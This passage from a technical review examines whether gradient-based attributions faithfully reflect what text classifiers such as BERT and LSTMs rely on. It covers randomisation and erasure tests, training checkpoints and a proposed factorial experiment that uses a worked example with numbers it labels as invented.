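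In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) argue that saturation is limited in large pretrained models because the ambiguity of language keeps them from fitting their data too closely. As evidence, they report the smallest and largest gradient values for three instruction-tuned models that classified food recalls and film reviews. The largest values averaged 1.04 on recalls and 0.58 on reviews for Llama 3-8B, but only 0.03 and 0.02 for Gemma-2B. They conclude that at least the two larger models were not saturated.

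Whether a gradient is small or large can be judged only by comparing it with the effect of removing the word, which has to be measured separately. Its size also depends on the scale of the embeddings, so gradients from different models aren't comparable. Even when the largest gradient in a text is far from zero, the gradients for other important words can have almost vanished.

All three models classified reviews much better than recalls, with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.95 on reviews and 0.30 to 0.36 on recalls. They also had smaller gradients on reviews. Saturation would produce this pattern. Randl and colleagues attribute the smaller gradients to evidence being spread over more words in a review, which is also plausible.

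Their argument fits pretraining better than ordinary fine-tuning. Many words can plausibly fill a gap in a sentence, so a language model should rarely give one word nearly all the probability. But a labelled film review has only one correct answer, and fine-tuning repeats the example for several epochs.

### Two randomisation tests

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested how much attributions depend on what a classifier has learned. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both to classify financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and short biographies labelled by profession. They put a small network with random starting weights, called the head, on top of each pretrained encoder. They fine-tuned at most the top two encoder layers, so most of each encoder kept its pretrained weights.

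The first test compared two trained classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the head. The two gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts, depending on the encoder and dataset. For the texts they agreed on, Zafar and colleagues took the 25% of tokens ranked highest by each model's attribution, then divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either.

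The second test made the same comparison between a trained classifier and a copy of it with random weights in the head. The table shows the average percentage overlap across the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. All three gradient methods use the L2 norm. Choosing tokens at random would give an overlap of about 14%.

| Attribution | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and random head |
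|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

An average overlap of 68% means that about four out of five top-ranked tokens were the same, but the overlap could be much lower for individual texts. Two BERT classifiers both labelled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive, but only "at" and "yarn" were among the six tokens with the highest gradient norms in both models.

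Zafar and colleagues treat such differences as a failure of the attribution methods, because they consider the two classifiers almost functionally equivalent. That seems too harsh, because two classifiers can reach the same label from different words, especially in a review with redundant evidence, and faithful attributions should then differ. KernelSHAP uses only the classifier's outputs for ablated texts, and its overlap between the two classifiers was no higher than the gradient norm's. The classifiers therefore probably responded differently to missing words, although random sampling in KernelSHAP would also lower its overlap.

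The second test is more damaging to the gradient norm. Randomising the head changed KernelSHAP's top tokens a great deal and the gradient norm's hardly more than retraining the head did. The chain rule suggests why. Let $h$ now be the encoder's output, and suppose that a random head makes $\nabla_h f$ a vector of independent components with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Then the expected squared gradient norm is

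$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_i^{\top}\nabla_h f\rVert_2^2=s^2\,\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. It measures how strongly token $i$ affects the encoder's output in general, without regard to any task. If some tokens affect that output much more strongly than others, they will rank highly for almost any head.

However, the classifier with a random head still retains some information about the task. On film-review sentences, BERT with a random head had an accuracy of 21%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and swapping its two labels would give 79%. Its encoder evidently still separated positive sentences from negative ones, but the random head happened to reverse the labels. Reversing the sign of the classifier's score reverses the signs of KernelSHAP's attributions but doesn't change the gradient norm, so on sentiment the second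 test may make the gradient norm look less sensitive than it is.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the biographies have 28 classes and accuracy with a random head was between 1% and 3%. On the biographies, the gradient norm's overlap averaged 71% with a random head and 76% between trained classifiers, compared with 32% and 72% for KernelSHAP.

Zafar and colleagues also ran an erasure test on both kinds of classifier. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, highest-scored first, until the label changed. The table shows the average percentage of tokens replaced for BERT, where lower is better.

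| Dataset | Gradient norm, trained | Random order, trained | Gradient norm, random head | Random order, random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 68 | 72 | 75 | 73 |
| Film-review sentences | 50 | 61 | 42 | 49 |
| Film reviews | 46 | 58 | 35 | 42 |
| Biographies | 28 | 51 | 14 | 25 |

With a random head, the gradient norm still beat random order on three of the four datasets. Across all 16 combinations, its average lead was 14 points with trained classifiers and 8 points with random heads. In the trained classifiers, KernelSHAP did better still, replacing only 22% of tokens in film-review sentences. Taking the dot product of gradient and input made the gradient methods worse in all but two cases, as in the other studies of BERT.

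A classifier with an untrained head still computes a definite function of the text, and a faithful attribution should find the words that affect it. Zafar and colleagues, however, question how much an attribution can reveal about the data if it does well on such a classifier. The result with an untrained head suggests that gradients and ablation partly agree before the head has learned anything. The increase from 8 to 14 points could come from training the head, but erasure scores can't be reliably compared across models.

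The test also can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, because Zafar and colleagues never randomised the encoder. They leave that to future work. If a transformer with entirely random weights showed the same lead, pretraining would not be needed to explain it.

### Attributions at successive checkpoints

The most direct way to find out when gradients become faithful is to compute them at several points during training. Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Translationese*, did this for classifiers that distinguish original German paragraphs from ones translated from Spanish. They trained one BERT model on the task from random weights. They trained another to predict 108 hand-crafted linguistic features of each paragraph, such as word-class frequencies, before fine-tuning it on the task. Both reached 89.3% accuracy.

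In the model that started from random weights, some integrated-gradients scores changed sign during training. In the model trained on linguistic features first, the pattern of scores changed little after the early checkpoints. This fits the idea that a good starting point matters more for attributions than fine-tuning. But stable scores can be consistently wrong, and Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues looked at individual example paragraphs without comparing the scores with ablations. They also computed the scores as signed sums with a padding baseline, a method that had often missed planted words in BERT.

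Learning hand-crafted features also differs greatly from predicting masked words. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues did fine-tune a standard pretrained multilingual BERT, which reached 92.2%. Its attributions broadly resembled those of the model trained from random weights, but some had the opposite sign and the highest scores fell on different words. Its top words for translated text included "nicaragua", "bilbao" and "colombia", so the classifier seems to have learned partly to recognise Spanish-speaking places.

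They also trained a model on the linguistic features, then froze its lower half and trained only the upper half on the task. Its attributions were more concentrated on a few tokens than those of the fully fine-tuned models. So fine-tuning more of the network doesn't necessarily make attributions more concentrated, although the half-frozen model's accuracy was only 67.5%.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) sets out a more systematic way to track a classifier. After every epoch of fine-tuning, it computes attributions for the same set of texts, takes absolute values, and divides by their sum:

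$$\tilde E_j=\frac{|E_j|}{\sum_k|E_k|+\varepsilon}$$

This shows whether attributions become more concentrated or move to other words during fine-tuning. But it hides any shrinkage that affects all the words equally, so checking for saturation also requires the original values.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) followed a larger decoder model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through twelve checkpoints of instruction and reasoning training. It computed attributions for the difference between the scores of two competing next tokens, which removes any function shared by all the scores. The attributions changed most between the first two checkpoints, with another drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000. But the paper followed only cases that the model got wrong at the first checkpoint. Attributions for such cases are likely to change early as the model corrects its mistakes, whether or not they become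 more faithful.

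## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Checkpoints of a single model show when its attributions change, but not which feature of the model was responsible. To find that out, an experimenter would train every combination of architecture, starting weights and fine-tuning method on the same data, and score all the models with the same tests.

### What each explanation predicts

The experimenter trains eight models, one for each combination of architecture (LSTM or transformer), starting weights (random or pretrained) and fine-tuning method (ordinary or masked). Masked fine-tuning hides a random share of the tokens in half of the training texts. For models with random starting weights, "fine-tuning" means training on the labelled task. A ninth model is a pretrained transformer with a frozen encoder, so only its classification layer learns the task. The experimenter also saves checkpoints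 during fine-tuning.

The table shows how well gradients should agree with ablation if one explanation were the whole story. The last row concerns planted shortcuts instead.

| Model or comparison | Architecture | Pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning | Changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random start, ordinary | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| LSTM, random start, masked | Low | Low | High | High | High |
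| LSTM, pretrained, ordinary | Low | High | High | Low | Low |
| LSTM, pretrained, masked | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Transformer, random start, ordinary | High | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Transformer, random start, masked | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Transformer, pretrained, ordinary | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Transformer, pretrained, masked | High | High | High | High | High |
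| Pretrained transformer, frozen encoder | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Checkpoints of the pretrained transformer in ordinary fine-tuning | High throughout | High throughout | Rising | Low throughout | Low throughout |
| Precision on planted shortcuts, masked compared with ordinary | Same | Same | Same | Higher | Same |

If training the whole network on labels makes gradients faithful, the eight main models should not differ, because all of them get that training. Only the frozen encoder and the checkpoints can test this explanation. The last two columns differ only in the final row, so ablation alone can't show whether masked fine-tuning improved the gradients or only the ablation test.

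The predictions in the architecture column are for the gradient norm. For gradient times input, the layer-normalisation argument predicts the opposite, with low scores in every transformer, including one with random weights.

### Two partial versions of the design

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) varied how much of BERT they trained. They wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, for instance changing "she" to "he" or "they", and trained classifiers to recognise the version, which only the changed words can predict. They scored attributions by mass accuracy, the share of a sentence's total attribution that falls on those words.

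When all gender-related words changed, the trained models had similar accuracy. Training only the classification layer gave 98.7%, training the embeddings as well gave 99.8%, and training the whole network gave 99.7%. Yet the second model, with trained embeddings and frozen attention layers, had the best attributions of the three.

Wilming and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention layer from random weights. Most attribution methods did much better on it than on BERT, and gradient times input did best. They attribute the improvement to the small model having no gender bias from pretraining, but it also has far fewer layers than BERT. If it has no layer normalisation (they mention none), gradient times input would also avoid the cancellation that affects it in BERT.

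Mass accuracy has two weaknesses here. If BERT relies on stereotyped words, an attribution that highlights them is faithful but gets a lower score. An attribution that highlights only one of two relevant words can also score 0.9 out of 1, so mass accuracy would not reveal the LSTM gradient norm's main failure, which is highlighting only one token of a planted pair.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, varied the architecture instead. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and a QRNN (a recurrent network that relies heavily on convolutions) to predict the next word in the same text. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict a grammatical property of the next word, such as whether a verb would be singular or plural. An attribution passed if its highest-scored noun of the relevant kind agreed with the prediction. The table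 shows pass rates averaged over four datasets.

| Attribution | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Here gradient times input does better in the transformer than in the LSTM, the opposite of the planted-word result. SmoothGrad's averaging nearly closes the gap, as expected if the LSTM's gradients varied more between neighbouring inputs, which the residual-connection hypothesis implies. But the test checks attributions against grammar rather than against what the model used, and the transformer had 16 layers to the LSTM's three. Ding and Koehn found that the gradient norm did much worse than gradient times input in early trials, which is unsurprising because an unsigned score can't distinguish nouns that support the prediction from nouns that oppose it.

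They also suggest that gradients fade as they pass back through a recurrent network, since the transformer's lead was largest on passages of several hundred words. But with gradient times input, the QRNN passed 67% of the time on those passages, the same as the transformer, so fading can't be a problem for every recurrent network.

### Measuring agreement with leave-one-out

For each text, the experimenter computes the rank correlation between gradient scores and leave-one-out effects, then averages the correlations over texts. Signed scores should be compared with signed leave-one-out effects, and the gradient norm with the absolute values of those effects. Otherwise, the norm's correlation falls when it gives a high score to a word that strongly opposes the label.

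The experiments should include ablations that replace a token with the zero vector, the mask token, the unknown-word token or text from an editor model, as well as ablations that delete it. For fixed replacements other than the zero vector, they should use the matching first-order estimate instead of gradient times input. This estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and replacement embeddings.

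The mask token appears many times in pretraining but never in ordinary classifier training, so in a classifier trained from random weights, the token's embedding keeps its random starting value. If pretraining seems to help only when the mask token is the replacement, the ablation test probably explains the benefit.

The unknown-word token is fairer if every model sees it in training. Bastings and colleagues trained their token partly through word dropout, which replaces random words with it. But word dropout at a high rate would be a kind of masked fine-tuning, so all the models need the same low rate.

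How much the operators agree can depend on a model's training, which this design is meant to vary. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that all seven of their replacement methods ranked attributions similarly in fine-tuned Gemma, but only the three editor models agreed well with one another in the instruction-tuned version. Checking agreement on one model is therefore not enough to justify using only the operator that needs the least compute.

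The remainder ratio $\rho$, which compares the errors of the first-order estimates with the ablation effects, helps explain a change in correlation. If the correlation rises and $\rho$ falls, the output has become closer to linear along the path to the replacement. If $\rho$ instead stays the same, the gradients rank the words better but don't predict the effects' sizes any better.

### Better gradients or a better test

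Measuring an attribution's precision on planted shortcuts doesn't involve removing words, so the result doesn't depend on how the classifier reacts to missing ones. An experimenter can fine-tune the same pretrained checkpoint twice on a dataset with planted tokens, once ordinarily and once with masking. If masked fine-tuning raises both the erasure score and the precision, the gradients have improved. If it raises only the erasure score, the most likely explanation is that the erasure test has changed.

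BERT's gradient norm already found nearly every planted token in most settings, leaving little room for improvement, so this comparison could be more informative with gradient times input on BERT, or with the gradient norm on planted pairs in the LSTM.

Masked fine-tuning sometimes hides "zeroa" but keeps the label that "zeroa" determined, so the classifier trains on some texts whose labels can't be inferred from the remaining words. This could change how much the classifier relies on the token. The experimenter should therefore check again that accuracy on complete planted texts is close to 100%. For the two-token rules, it would also help to test texts that contain only one of the tokens.

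BERT's gradient norm may also favour new tokens because their embeddings start out small, regardless of their effect on the label. To test this, the experimenter can insert a third new token at random, as a placebo with no connection to the label. If the gradient norm ranks it near the top, some of the success with "zeroa" came from the token's newness. Measuring precision before any training would also reveal this bias. Without it, one planted token in a 20-token text should come first about 5% of the time.

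For the frozen encoder, the planted word should be a familiar one rather than a new token. A new token's embedding would stay random, and the classification layer might be unable to detect it. In GECOBench, a classification layer on a frozen BERT could recognise the changed pronouns and nouns almost perfectly.

Another experiment needs no planted words and would partly fill a gap in the work of Madsen and colleagues, who did not test ordinary fine-tuning. An experimenter could rank tokens by the ordinary model's gradients on complete texts, then test those rankings on the masked model. If they did as well as the masked model's own rankings, the higher scores would come from the test. If they did worse, the gradients would have changed, though perhaps only because the two models rely on different words. For a fair comparison, neither ranking should be recomputed as the test masks more tokens.

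### Controls

In the planted-word tests, the LSTM's accuracy on ordinary film-review sentences was 87.8% and BERT's was 93.1%. On Toxicity, their accuracies were almost equal, at 92.5% and 93.2%, but the gradient norm still did far better in BERT, so unequal accuracy is unlikely to explain that result. Unequal accuracy could matter more for agreement with leave-one-out, which depends on everything the classifier has learned about the texts.

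Comparing models only on texts that all of them label correctly, within narrow bands of confidence, would control for accuracy and limit differences in saturation. This is better than stopping the more accurate model early, which would equalise accuracy but also shorten fine-tuning, one of the things under study.

The texts should have equal length. Bastings and colleagues found that attribution methods mostly did worse on longer inputs, and a long text adds many unimportant words whose ranking is close to random. Short and long texts can be tested separately.

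The LSTM and the transformer also need the same tokeniser and embedding layer, including position embeddings and the first normalisation. In the planted-word tests, the LSTM used GloVe word vectors, while BERT used its own embeddings. An experimenter can then train a second LSTM without the normalisation. If gradient times input works only in the second LSTM, layer normalisation causes the failure, rather than the rest of the transformer.

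Experimenters should report results for signed and unsigned scores separately, because averaging them would hide the reversal between BERT and the LSTM. They should also use classifiers with a single raw score, or take the difference between two class scores, so that a function added to every class score cannot affect the gradients.

Each architecture needs several seeds and at least two or three sizes, because both can change the results. In GECOBench, the small attention model averaged 85.1% on the harder dataset, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points over five seeds. When Ding and Koehn replaced their four-layer QRNN with a three-layer copy trained to imitate it, integrated gradients' pass rate on one dataset rose from 0.80 to 0.98. They also varied the transformer's depth, width and number of attention heads, but found no clear trend.

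### A worked example with invented numbers

Take only the models with ordinary fine-tuning, and let $L_R$ and $L_P$ be the average correlation with leave-one-out for LSTMs with random and pretrained starts. $T_R$ and $T_P$ are the same for transformers. The two main effects and the interaction are

$$A=\frac{T_R+T_P}{2}-\frac{L_R+L_P}{2},\qquad P=\frac{L_P+T_P}{2}-\frac{L_R+T_R}{2}$$

$$I=(T_P-T_R)-(L_P-L_R)$$

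$A$ is the effect of architecture, $P$ is the effect of pretraining, and $I$ is how much more pretraining helps the transformer than the LSTM. All the correlations below are invented.

| Invented pattern | $L_R$ | $L_P$ | $T_R$ | $T_P$ | $A$ | $P$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture alone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretraining alone | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
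| Separate contributions | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Combined effect | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Comparing an LSTM trained from random weights with a pretrained BERT measures only $L_R$ and $T_P$. These would be 0.30 and 0.65 in all four cases, so the comparison couldn't distinguish the cases.

For the last pattern, the calculation is

$$A=\frac{0.35+0.65}{2}-\frac{0.30+0.40}{2}=0.15$$

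$$P=\frac{0.40+0.65}{2}-\frac{0.30+0.35}{2}=0.20$$

$$I=(0.65-0.35)-(0.40-0.30)=0.20$$

Switching from an LSTM to a transformer without pretraining adds only 0.05, and pretraining the LSTM adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 of the total difference of 0.35 appears only in the pretrained transformer, so the main effects are misleading if read alone. This would favour an explanation in which pretraining changes something that only the transformer has, such as its attention layers or how much of the signal passes through its residual connections.

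If the frozen encoder scored 0.60, most of the benefit would be present before the encoder learned anything about the task, and fine-tuning it would add only 0.05. If the frozen encoder scored 0.35 instead, pretraining would help only by giving fine-tuning a better starting point.

The interaction is harder to measure than the main effects. If correlations vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each cell has five independent seeds, the standard error is $0.05/\sqrt5\approx0.022$ for each main effect and 0.045 for the interaction. An interaction of 0.20 would be clear, but one of 0.05 would not. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many seeds.

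The same calculation works for masked fine-tuning, which adds a third main effect and further interactions. The calculation should be repeated for each gradient score and replacement operator. With gradient times input, a negative $A$ and a $P$ close to zero would favour the layer-normalisation explanation.

### Models and data that already exist

Pretraining takes the most computation, and most of it is already done for transformers. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each took 4.5 days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. For five of the models, they also released 28 pretraining checkpoints each, the earliest after 20,000 of the two million steps.

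An experimenter could use these checkpoints to vary the amount of pretraining, fine-tuning from random weights and from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and two million steps. If pretraining improves gradient attributions, their agreement with leave-one-out should rise with the number of pretraining steps, and the results would show whether most of the gain comes early.

Sellam and colleagues also provide a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the pretraining seeds and the test texts. Ordinary and masked fine-tuning can start from the same checkpoint, so the method can compare them in pairs and remove some of the variation caused by the seed. An LSTM and a transformer can't share a checkpoint, so the method treats their errors as independent.

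The pretrained LSTM is harder to find. The closest match is the model in *Masked ELMo* (Senay and Salin, 2020), an LSTM pretrained to predict masked words, as BERT is. They report that it is competitive with transformers on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. The design would need several such models with different seeds, so some new pretraining is probably unavoidable.

Hybrid models could help isolate the effect of recurrence. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) combines bidirectional LSTM layers with a transformer and keeps BERT's inputs and pretraining objective. *Simple Recurrence Improves Masked Language Models* (2022) adds a small recurrent module to BERT and reports consistent improvements. If recurrence itself makes the gradient norm match ablation less closely, the match should be worse in these hybrids than in BERT, even though they keep much of BERT's design.

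The datasets and code for planted shortcuts, GECOBench and masked fine-tuning are also public. With five seeds per cell, the eight main models require 40 training runs for each dataset, and the frozen encoder adds five.

### What the design can't settle

An LSTM may not learn as much from pretraining as a transformer does, even with the same text and objective. In the invented example, pretraining helped the transformer three times as much as it helped the LSTM. Transformers may benefit more from equally good pretraining, or the LSTM's pretraining may have been worse.

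The early BERT checkpoints partly solve this problem. The experimenter can choose one that predicts masked words about as well as the pretrained LSTM, provided both use the same tokeniser and test text. But a partly trained transformer and a fully trained LSTM could make the same number of errors and still have learned different things.

Transformers with random starting weights raise a similar difficulty, because they often do worse than pretrained ones unless the task is easy. Accuracy is simple to match on the easier GECOBench dataset, where all gender-related words change and every trained model got almost everything right. However, results there might not apply to long film reviews with mixed evidence.

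"Architecture" also covers attention, residual connections, normalisation and depth, so a large architecture effect would not show which of these mattered. Removing them one at a time could show this, but a deep transformer without residual connections may not train well enough to compare.

Finally, the two main measurements could disagree because they have different limits. Leave-one-out can miss words that make each other redundant, such as "great" and "superb", and planted shortcuts test only simple rules. If masked fine-tuning improved precision on planted words but didn't change the correlation with leave-one-out, the gradients might have become more faithful in a way that removing single words can't detect.
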